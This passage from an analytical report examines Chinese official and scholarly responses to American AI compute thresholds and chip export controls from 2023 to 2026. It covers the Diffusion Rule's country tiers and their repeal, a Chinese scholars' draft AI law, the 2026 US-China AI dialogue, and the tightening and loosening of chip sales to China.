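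Hmaidi and Chang came closer to the Chinese position. They wrote that the rule conflated keeping advanced technology from China with keeping the United States in charge of AI, and that few allies accepted an American claim to "hegemony". Both governments tended to treat these as a single issue. Washington used the danger from China's military to justify a general American lead, while Beijing used the unfairness of that lead to condemn controls on its military's suppliers. A European government could reject both arguments without contradicting itself.

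Complaints about the tiers were also similar but had different aims. Guo objected to ranking countries at all. The Commission argued that Washington had ranked some EU members too low, and CSIS said much the same of Poland and the Baltic states. Those countries' exclusion from the top tier also weakens Guo's claim that the ranking followed closeness to Washington, since few countries had worked harder to build close ties with it. CSIS suspected that Washington also considered how well each country could enforce export controls, which fits the criteria that BIS published.

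Nvidia was the main exception to the consensus on China. In January 2025 the company attacked the new worldwide limits. In May, after the US government had also restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the American chip controls on China a failure.

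## Whether China objects to compute thresholds or to who sets them

Chinese officials often complain about American control of computing power, but they have said little about whether compute is a sensible way to decide which AI models to regulate. Their complaints fit two explanations. China may oppose any limit tied to compute because it has fewer advanced chips than the United States. Or it might accept a compute limit if Washington did not set it and it treated Chinese and American developers alike.

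The evidence weakly suggests that China objects to who sets compute thresholds rather than to the thresholds themselves. The main support for this is that a group of Chinese scholars put compute into their own draft AI law. Neither the US nor China has publicly proposed a compute limit that would bind both countries equally, so Chinese officials haven't had to say whether they would accept one.

### The scholars' draft law

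Seven Chinese experts published a draft AI law, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), on March 16, 2024, four and a half months after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The draft proposed extra duties for "critical AI". Six of the experts taught at universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, was an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

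Article 50 of the draft lists four kinds of critical AI. The first two are defined by how the AI is used, and cover AI in critical information infrastructure and AI that significantly affects someone's life, freedom or dignity. The third covers foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, once they reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". The fourth covers any other kinds that other laws add.

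The draft gives no numbers for compute, parameters or scale of use, and doesn't make clear whether a model must meet a threshold for all three. If it does, a huge model with no users would not count as critical AI. Under Biden's order, compute alone was enough to require reporting.

Under the draft, officials would identify critical AI and announce the results. A company that provides such a system to users would have seven working days after being notified to register it on a national platform. The regulator would then have 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material. American developers had to work out for themselves whether they had crossed the threshold.

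Registration is only the first duty. Developers and providers of critical AI would also have to:

- assess its security risks at least once a year, themselves or through an outside organisation, fix any problems and report to the regulator;
- set up a security office and publish contact details for the person in charge of it;
- tell users about security risks they find;
- keep an emergency plan and, after an incident, activate it, take remedial action and report promptly. They could shut the system down temporarily if necessary.

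Under the draft, regulators could inspect and test critical AI at random and commission audits. These powers go further than Biden's reporting duty, but neither regime limits how much compute a developer may use. The draft therefore accepts compute as a trigger for regulation, but it isn't evidence for or against accepting a ceiling.

The compute criterion does not depend on a developer's nationality, but other parts of the draft would probably be less even-handed in effect. Companies with critical AI would have to give priority to "secure and trustworthy" equipment, which officials could easily interpret as Chinese equipment. Article 2 extends the law to AI activity outside China that may affect China's security, public interests, or the rights of people and organisations there. A Chinese regulator could use it to claim authority over a model trained in Texas. MOFCOM condemned similar extraterritorial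 jurisdiction in the Diffusion Rule, although the Chinese claim would be based on effects inside China, while the American one was based on the use of American technology.

China's legislature has not adopted the draft. In late 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China described Beijing's approach as adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate one. But the drafters were not outsiders. Zhang Linghan, who led the group, later wrote an article in *Science* with other experts, including some from Alibaba and DeepSeek, suggesting "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models. The draft is good evidence that a compute criterion was respectable among Chinese AI lawyers in 2024, but weak evidence of what the government would agree to in a negotiation.

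ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, published in September 2024, says China's government had "also looked at measuring computing power" to decide which systems needed safeguards. It names no agency or document and may be referring to the scholars' draft. It also mistakes the 10^26 threshold for a number of operations per second, so its wording is weak evidence.

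### A Chinese comparison of foreign rules

How Chinese experts described foreign compute thresholds can also show what they thought of them. *International Comparison and Inspiration of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Policies and Measures* (Wang, Chen and Xiong, 2024), by analysts at a Chinese Academy of Sciences library in Chengdu, compared European, American and British AI regulation in August 2024. It does not mention the compute thresholds in the American order or the European Union's AI Act, although both existed by then.

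They describe Biden's order in one sentence as a set of comprehensive principles meant to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting civil rights, competition and national security. They do not treat American regulation as a threat, and they call it looser than Europe's and more concerned with promoting industry. As evidence, they cite the 61 notable models that American institutions produced in 2023, compared with 15 from China, and American private investment almost nine times as large as China's.

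Wang and colleagues use the article's harshest phrase for Europe, saying the EU's rules continue its "long-arm jurisdiction" because they apply to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based. They still want a Chinese AI agency to stay in touch with companies and steer them towards complying early, so that foreign regulators don't block the companies' exports.

They worry mainly about who writes the rules. They argue that if the United States and Europe settle on standards that conflict with China's ideas about AI development, Chinese AI will be badly constrained. They therefore want China to take part in international rule-making, and even lead it. This fits well with the explanation that China objects to who sets the thresholds.

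One sentence in the same passage could support the opposite reading. The analysts write that China's AI had developed to a leading level while the world lacked uniform regulatory standards, which could mean that any common standard would put China at some disadvantage, whoever wrote it. But they also recommend that China help write such standards, and they never connect the worry to computing power. The article is by library analysts, and it may omit the thresholds only because it summarises each law briefly.

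### What Chinese rules count

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and managing them by grade and category, but it doesn't propose compute or anything else as the measure of risk. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the global AI supply chain. Beijing could therefore accept a compute threshold under the first principle and oppose an American chip quota under the second without contradicting itself.

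Later Chinese documents filled in part of that gap, but with other measures:

| Document | What it does | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Sets out a system for grading AI risks | Where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it |
| Guidelines on AI emergency response, September 2025 | Sorts incidents into four levels | Importance of the services or data affected, business losses and social harm |
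| Revised Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Promises state support for AI research, data and compute | Nothing; it adds no duties for developers |
| Draft rules on human-like chatbots, December 2025 | Would require security assessments of popular services | A million registered users, or 100,000 a month |

None of these four documents uses a compute figure to decide what to regulate, though one could appear in a narrower technical standard or a rule from 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls the Framework the closest thing China has to an official classification of the most serious AI risks. The Framework's grading system is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a threshold for advanced models, since more capable and widely used models tend to use more compute.

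The compute figure may be missing because officials expect to negotiate with a country that has more chips and do not want to endorse compute as a measure of danger. It is at least as likely that the omission reflects the priorities of the Cyberspace Administration, which clears generative AI services before release and has always been most concerned with the content they show the public. A small model can be used to spread forbidden content to millions of people, so counting users serves the agency's purpose better than counting operations.

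The compute figures in Chinese policy are mostly minimum targets. In October 2023 the industry ministry and other agencies set a goal of more than 300 exaflops of national computing capacity by 2025, where an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. The scholars' draft likewise has two articles on building and sharing compute infrastructure, including public computing power for small companies, but only one clause on compute as a sign of risk. People who see compute mainly as something their country needs more of might be reluctant to cap it, but that reluctance is also common in Washington.

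### Whether a common limit would hurt China

The scarcity explanation assumes that a country with fewer chips loses from a compute limit. This depends on the kind of limit.

A reporting threshold requires developers to do some paperwork and give up some confidentiality. The burden is greatest for whoever trains the most large models, which in the near future would probably be American companies.

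A ceiling on the size of a single training run would also restrain the leader first. DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations to train. If DeepSeek had then quadrupled its largest run every year, it would have needed about two and a half years to reach 10^26. Until then, a ceiling at that level would not have constrained DeepSeek, but American competitors with larger clusters would have had to hold back. If Chinese developers use compute as efficiently as Lu and Cai say, an equal ceiling would suit them even better.

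The leading country would keep some advantages under such a ceiling. It might already have trained models above the ceiling, and it could use its extra chips to run more experiments or serve more customers. A country that expected to catch up might also refuse a ceiling that it would one day reach.

A limit on each country's total stock of chips is much worse for the country that is behind, because it would preserve the gap if it froze existing shares. China has the strongest reason to fear this kind of limit, and the Diffusion Rule's quotas put a similar one on middle-tier countries. A Chinese expert would therefore have a good argument that a hardware freeze favours the United States, but a poor argument that a reporting threshold does.

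Another possible objection is that compute is a bad measure of danger. Western critics made this objection to the 10^26 threshold in 2024. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist at the AI company Cohere, wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such figures as a proxy for risk, according to ABC News. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said the measure was becoming obsolete because developers were already doing more with smaller models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, admitted that the thresholds didn't capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought that was no reason to do nothing.

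In their main statements against the outbound investment rule and the Diffusion Rule, MOFCOM and the Foreign Ministry complained about national security, trade and fairness. They did not use Hooker's argument there, although it came from a Western scientist and applied directly to the American thresholds. This suggests the choice of measure was not what bothered them, though diplomats may just prefer arguments that need no technical explanation.

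The official statement closest to the scarcity explanation came on September 9, 2026. Washington had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. MOFCOM called the accusation proof that the United States was pursuing a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said distillation was a normal technique that American firms also used on Chinese models, and that Washington wanted to keep other countries from sharing in the benefits of AI.

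MOFCOM was complaining that the United States has too much of the world's computing power, but China could share that complaint and still accept a limit on compute. Someone who objects to an American monopoly might welcome a rule that stopped American companies from training ever larger models. The dispute was also more about copying than about computing. Distillation lets a developer get some of the benefit of a competitor's expensive training run cheaply, and American companies have an obvious reason to object to that even if they don't want to monopolise chips.

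### The 2026 dialogue

The official dialogue on AI that China and the United States began in 2026 is the best opportunity to find out what Beijing thinks of shared limits. It grew out of Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May. The channel behind the 2024 Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the dialogue was about AI's "risks and benefits" and that the next round would be in November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's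 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026).

Neither government has announced compute limits as a topic for their talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American agenda on November 10, and *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

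The two governments discuss chips as a trade dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent defends the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the argument over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

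The US government has also become less interested in compute as a test. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. According to Asia Society, intelligence and security agencies select the models using a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. If the two governments ever discuss a common threshold, it may well be based on models' dangerous abilities. China has less reason to think that such a threshold would lock in an American advantage in chips, but its officials might distrust a benchmark they weren't allowed to see.

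The dialogue offers some evidence on who Beijing thinks should make the rules. On September 28 a foreign reporter told Guo Jiakun that the new arrangement looked more like the American approach, with its narrow focus on safety and alerts, and asked whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik, Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to Washington. China has also been building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi has said would work on governance rules and technical standards.

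EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety while Trump opposed global regulation. China appeared more open to common limits, although Xi's call for human control did not commit it to any particular limit, and asking for shared rules carries little risk when the other side has already refused them.

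The ministries that speak for China in public might not decide its position on compute thresholds. According to Asia Society, the Foreign Ministry lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct the agencies that run AI policy, and more powerful bodies can overrule MOFCOM. No single Chinese agency has both the skill to evaluate the most advanced models and the authority to act on the results. If an American negotiator proposed a compute threshold, Beijing might not have a position ready.

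China's view of controls seems to be changing as Chinese models improve. In July 2026, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li 2026) reported that Beijing was considering its own controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. If Beijing adopts them, MOFCOM will find it hard to argue that controls on weights are wrong in principle, though it could still object that American controls are unfair to China.

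### Statements that would settle it

The two explanations predict the same reaction to most of what Washington has actually done. A government short of chips would condemn rules that keep chips from it, and so would a government that resented American control. The statements of January 2025 therefore can't separate them. Other cases could:

| Case | If scarcity is the reason | If control is the reason |
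|---|---|---|
| A compute threshold in Chinese law | Beijing avoids it | Beijing may adopt one |
| The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations | Beijing criticises the use of compute | Beijing accepts it, or complains only about Europe's reach |
| An equal ceiling on training runs, under the UN | Beijing refuses, because it would favour the leader | Beijing is willing to negotiate |
| An American offer of equal limits on both countries | Beijing refuses | Beijing asks for a neutral body to run it |

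The European threshold is the most useful case for now, because it already exists. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is low enough to matter to Chinese companies that sell in Europe. American rules are open to two complaints, that foreigners set them and that they discriminate by nationality. Only the first applies to the European threshold, which covers every developer. If Chinese officials accepted it, that would suggest they mainly object to discrimination. If they attacked it as long-arm jurisdiction, without also attacking the use of compute itself, that would suggest they object to any foreign government setting the rules.

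Suppose Washington offered to have both countries report every training run above 10^26 operations to the same international body, and China refused. The refusal alone would not show whether China objected to the threshold or to who set it, because China might only be protecting military secrets or hiding how many smuggled chips it had. The reason it gave would be better evidence. If an official said the threshold would hold back countries with less computing power, that would be the scarcity argument. Asking for the UN to choose the number would be the argument about control.

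## Whether the American ranking of countries was permanent

The Diffusion Rule's ranking of countries was not permanent. It stayed on the books for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026. But people who call the American hierarchy permanent can mean different things, and the evidence is better for some of them than for others:

- The country tiers would last. They didn't.
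- Washington would keep denying China its best chips, whatever form the rules took. It has done so since October 2022, although it has moved the line.
- The United States would keep its lead in computing power. Two administrations have made this their aim, but no regulation can guarantee it.

### The argument that only the form changed

Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University's AI governance centre make the fullest Chinese case that the American ranking of countries is lasting, in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). They argue that Washington kept changing its methods but remained the "gatekeeper of global AI infrastructure", deciding which countries and companies could build large data centres. They call Biden's Diffusion Rule largely defensive and Trump's policies more aggressive and transactional.

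Their main evidence is a draft BIS rule that Bloomberg reported on March 5, 2026. It would have treated buyers differently depending on how much computing power they wanted. The draft measured purchases in GB300s, Nvidia chips with about 3.8 times the TPP of an H100.

| Size of purchase | Equivalent in H100s | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 GB300s | Up to 3,800 | Exemption, probably with checks on the customer |
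| 1,000 to 200,000 | 3,800 to 760,000 | Approval from Washington before applying for a licence |
| More than 200,000 for one owner | Over 760,000 | Security assurances from the host government, and "matching investment" in American AI |

Yao and Li expected that middle-sized buyers would have to reveal what a data centre was for, who was renting it and even the design of the models it ran. They thought American officials might also claim a right to enter foreign data centres, inspect the servers and read their logs to check that nobody had leased them to Chinese companies. They thought this would turn data centres in Europe and Southeast Asia into something like American "enclaves".

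Their example of matching investment is the United Arab Emirates, which removed Huawei equipment, accepted American security conditions and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. The example supports a link between investment and access, but it doesn't show how much investment is needed for a given number of chips. The pledge comes to $40 million per approved chip, so the Emirates must have wanted much more from Washington than this one approval.

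Yao and Li took the purchase sizes and the conditions on the largest projects from press reports, but they inferred much of the rest from existing American practice. For example, they took the idea of tracking each chip's location from a bill that was still before Congress. Their account of the draft is therefore partly a forecast of how BIS would have applied it.

The draft is also better evidence of gatekeeping than of a lasting ranking of countries. Its reported tiers were based on the size of the purchase. A German company that wanted 5,000 GB300s would have needed American approval, just as a Polish one would. Under the Diffusion Rule, the German company was usually exempt and the Polish one was subject to a quota. The draft would have given Washington more control over its closest partners while removing much of their advantage over other countries. Saif Khan, a former Biden official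 whom Yao and Li quote, objected to this and suspected that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than it wanted security.

The draft was short-lived. Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 per cent after the Bloomberg report. A White House official told Axios that the text did not reflect the president's position, and another called it "a very, very early set of ideas". BIS had sent a rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26 and withdrew it on March 13, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News. According to the government's published agenda, the rule would have rescinded portions of the Diffusion Rule and set up a simpler system. By dropping it, BIS left Biden's tiers in the regulations for another eight months.

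Yao and Li reasonably treat the draft as a clue to what some American officials wanted, since it had reached formal review. But the White House disowned it within days, so it is weak evidence of a settled plan.

### The American AI Exports Program

On March 16, three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration, opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had ordered in July 2025. Groups of American-led companies had 90 days from April 1 to propose "full-stack" packages for sale abroad. A package includes chips and servers, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries.

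The program has two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium covers every layer and keeps a standard offer ready for any approved buyer. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a single deal and supplies only the layers the deal needs, so smaller companies can take part. The Secretary of Commerce chooses the consortia after consulting other officials, including the Secretaries of State and Energy.

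Yao and Li see the program as another way to pursue the draft rule's aim. Under the draft, Washington would have checked buyers one at a time. Under the program, it picks the sellers and, through them, influences what the rest of the world builds. A country that buys a whole package gets American hardware, models and security standards together, and its engineers learn CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. Any one part is then expensive to replace.

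This is a good argument about dependence, but "gatekeeper" is the wrong word for a government that is trying to sell. The program can't stop anyone from buying elsewhere. An Indonesian ministry that dislikes the American package can build on free, downloadable Chinese models instead. Washington acts as a gatekeeper only if it also restricts the chips, which BIS does through licences. The program is also hard to reconcile with Guo's charge in January 2025 that Washington wanted to deprive developing countries of technology, since Axios reported that the Trump team was looking for ways to spread American AI in those countries.

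Yao and Li claim that Washington keeps trying to hold its position as gatekeeper, but they do not predict that the hierarchy will last. Their claim is easier to defend than a prediction that Washington will succeed. They write that American export policy "remains in flux", and that charging the world for access could split AI into an American camp and another that is forced to develop independently. If the second camp succeeded, the United States would no longer be the gatekeeper.

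### What the Diffusion Rule allowed, and how it ended

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the Diffusion Rule open to revision by issuing it as an interim final rule with a request for comments. The country quotas covered only 2025 to 2027. The cutoff for controlling closed model weights would have risen with the best model with published weights, and a government could have doubled its quota by giving security assurances.

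The country lists could change too. BIS said it had picked the 18 partners partly for their measures against diversion, which other governments could adopt. It could have added a country by regulation, without a vote in Congress. But a country that met the criteria had no right to promotion, so Poland could have met all of them and stayed in the middle tier.

China's place was much more fixed. The bottom tier followed the list of countries under an American arms embargo, and China has been under one since the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Stricter policing of chip smuggling would not have moved it up. The charge that the ranking was permanent was therefore more reasonable for China than for the developing countries that Guo claimed to be defending.

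Executive Order 14110 was easier to end than the Diffusion Rule, since a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order's reporting threshold did not rank countries.

The Diffusion Rule took longer because it was a regulation. The Commerce Department's May 2025 announcement exists in two versions. GAO notes that the department "announced" a rescission on the web page but "initiated" one in the PDF. The department later explained that it had only begun the process. GAO accepted this, but decided that telling officials not to enforce the regulation against anyone was itself a new rule, which the department should have sent to Congress.

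For 18 months, every country formally remained in its tier, while American officials acted as if the tiers no longer existed. Prosecutions were unlikely after the government publicly promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. But the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters in 2026 to keep checking their sales against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law.

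The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, in a Bureau of Industry and Security regulation on a different subject, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It removed the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it also removed the control on closed model weights, along with the 10^26-operation threshold for exporting them.

BIS dropped the country tiers that made the Diffusion Rule famous. It kept two other parts, the exception for chips that companies need in manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips made abroad. MOFCOM had complained about this extraterritorial jurisdiction in January 2025 but had not mentioned the tiers.

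### Where countries stood in late 2026

BIS replaced the tiers with a simpler ranking based on the risk that chips would reach China. The new regulation restores the pre-2025 licence requirements and also covers Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries where BIS saw a high risk of diversion.

| Buyer's country | Before January 2025 | Diffusion Rule | From November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No licence | Usually exempt | No licence |
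| Poland | No licence | Quota | No licence |
| Malaysia | No licence | Quota | Licence, unless the buyer or its parent is American |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence | Quota | Licence |
| China | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Licence, reviewed case by case for chips up to about the H200's level |

Poland moved down in January 2025 and then back up, while Malaysia moved down and stayed there. Only China was in the most restricted group throughout. The positions of the countries in the middle changed twice in two years, so it is hard to call them permanent, though these countries had good reason to complain that American policy was unpredictable.

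The treatment of American companies is better evidence for Yao and Li's view. An American cloud company can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the sale, but a Malaysian company needs a licence. The Diffusion Rule also made it easier for countries like Malaysia to rent computing power from American companies than to own it. This preference for American companies has continued through a change of president and the repeal of the tiers.

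The regulation also lets Washington lower a country's ranking. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under export control law. It describes no similar procedure for moving countries up, though it is taking comments until January 2027 and can amend the list.

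### Denying China and staying ahead of it

The 2026 rules loosened one of China's routes to advanced chips and tightened another. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, and AMD's similar MI325X.

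Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions. An exporter has to show that:

- the United States has enough of the chip, and American customers will not have to wait longer because of the sale;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export;
- the buyer has procedures to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely;
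- the total computing power going to China and Macau stays below half of what American customers have received.

Trump also put a 25 per cent tariff on chips of this kind that pass through the United States on the way to foreign customers. The tariff carried out a December 2025 promise that the government would take a quarter of H200 sales to China.

The US government collects a quarter of the price of the newly eligible chips, so it is no longer simply denying them to China. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia had designed for China under the tighter limits of October 2023. Critics in Washington thought the change went too far. According to Yao and Li, Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS warned that exports of all the newly eligible chips could narrow the American lead.

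But the conditions also protect that lead. The limit of one half means that China can get at most a third of the combined computing power that American and Chinese customers receive under the policy. The performance ceiling excludes Nvidia's newest chips. The gap between Nvidia's top chips and those China could hope to buy still narrowed, from about 6.7 times the TPP in late 2023 (H100 compared with H20) to about 3.8 times in early 2026 (GB300 compared with H200).

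Washington could let China buy better chips every year and still keep it behind. Suppose the TPP of the best American chip doubles every two years, and China may always buy chips with a quarter of that TPP. The TPP of the chips China can import then also doubles every two years, but stays four years behind. Yao and Li similarly write that ceilings on volume and performance could hold foreign competitors in a "long-term follower position" more cheaply than a complete ban. This works only while those competitors depend on American chips, and a better Chinese chip would end that dependence.

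Mayer Brown cites reports that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. So for at least part of early 2026, China was limiting its own access to chips that Washington had become willing to sell.

In November, BIS tightened the rules on the other route, renting chips in foreign data centres. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies to the combined total of data centres networked to share work. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose social media posts or products in an online shop.

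The limit equals about 760 H100s. These would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations at the rate assumed earlier, but they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months. The limit is therefore high enough to train a capable model but not a frontier one. BIS will consider licences case by case, so the effect will depend on how many it grants.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a gap between shipping chips and renting them. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend since October 2022 towards wider controls on China, "albeit in fits and starts". The H200 decision was one interruption to that trend.

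Washington has kept the most advanced chips from China under both Biden and Trump, so on this record it is fair to describe its policy as one of lasting denial, though China's position can still improve. The policy also rests mostly on regulations that a president can reverse. Some members of Congress wanted to change that. At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked Congress to reverse the H200 policy and replace it with "durable guardrails." A law limiting chip sales to China would be much closer to permanent than the Diffusion Rule was.

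The American aim of staying ahead in AI has been more stable than the rules meant to serve it. When Trump's Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said it was acting to "maintain global AI dominance", according to GAO. Biden's officials had also cited American leadership as a reason for adopting the rule's country tiers. This is the best evidence for the Chinese view that the aim outlasted the rule. But because the same aim was used to justify both policies, it is a poor guide to which countries will need a licence next year.

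In June 2026 the Trump administration extended this aim to finished models. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that export controls would apply to its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models. The controls applied to all locations outside the United States and to foreigners inside it, and Anthropic shut off the models worldwide while it discussed how to restore them. The Diffusion Rule had not restricted ordinary access to models, so Trump's officials went further than Biden's on this point.

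The article argues that access to the best models now also comes in tiers, with the American government first, trusted partners next and everyone else last. That describes the voluntary testing arrangements of June 2026 fairly well. The order to Anthropic was cruder because it treated German and Chinese customers the same.

### Chinese official language after the withdrawal

When Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also gave Beijing something new to condemn. The Commerce Department issued guidance that day that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would break American export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The department also planned to warn companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. The earlier controls on chip sales to China stayed in force, as Morrison Foerster's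 *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied on May 16 with most of the charges from January: an overstretched idea of national security, long-arm jurisdiction and malicious suppression. Lin promised to protect China's "own right to development", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025). Five days later MOFCOM told Washington to respect other nations' rights to develop technology. As reported by Xinhua and China Daily, neither statement mentions the tiers or welcomes their end.

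The tiers had drawn only general promises of "necessary measures" in January. MOFCOM's statement was much more concrete when Washington tried to stop the world from buying Chinese chips. It warned that any organisation or person who enforced the American guidance, or helped to, might break China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A company with business in both countries could thus face penalties in the United States for using Ascend chips and in China for refusing them. *China vows to counter US curbs on AI chips* (Wang and Ma, 2025) quotes Yang Jie, a Shanghai lawyer, as saying that China now had a stronger legal framework than when the first Trump administration sanctioned Huawei.

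A year later, the official criticism was narrower. Asked on June 4, 2026 about an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip rules, MOFCOM spokesperson He Yongqian said the United States had abused export controls and harmed Chinese companies and supply chains, and called for an end to discriminatory measures against China. Xinhua's short report, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026), contains no argument about developing countries or a ranking of countries.

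The word "hegemonic" appeared again in July, in a dispute over distillation. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, American officials accused the company of distilling American models. MOFCOM called the accusation and the threat of sanctions "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies distilled Chinese models too.

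MOFCOM was objecting to an accusation of theft and a threat of sanctions, and didn't mention chips or tiers, so this phrase doesn't show that Beijing's position is a single complaint about a permanent hierarchy. MOFCOM also said that some Chinese models were already among the best in the world and that innovation was "not the exclusive preserve of any one side", which makes it hard for Beijing to claim that Washington has fixed China in second place. The September charge of a "computing power monopoly" came closer to that claim, but it arose from the same dispute.

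In October, MOFCOM opposed a US order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It called the products safe and reliable, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). By then Beijing was defending Chinese companies' sales as well as their chip supply.

The November regulation was a good occasion to revive Guo's argument of January 2025, because it singled out four developing countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand) and exempted American companies operating there. Asked about it on November 17, Guo called it "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports a complaint about interference with China's trade with other countries and harm to Chinese companies, but nothing about the four countries' right to develop.

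MOFCOM took the same position that day and threatened countermeasures only if Washington insisted on going its own way. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), it asked the United States to return to "consultation and cooperation" and said the regulation departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the regulation took effect, and Xi spoke of the need to "manage differences", as Ng reports. MOFCOM may have shown restraint more because of the meeting than because of any view of American policy. Even so, it treated the restrictions as something Washington could still be persuaded to change.

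## Whether the controls held back Chinese AI

American chip controls have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had, but its best AI models are only several months behind the best American ones. This result doesn't quite match what either Guo or Chinese analysts said. Guo said in January 2025 that Washington was depriving China of the right to progress, while the analysts expected the controls to slow China only briefly, if at all, and to push it into making better chips.

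### What would count as evidence

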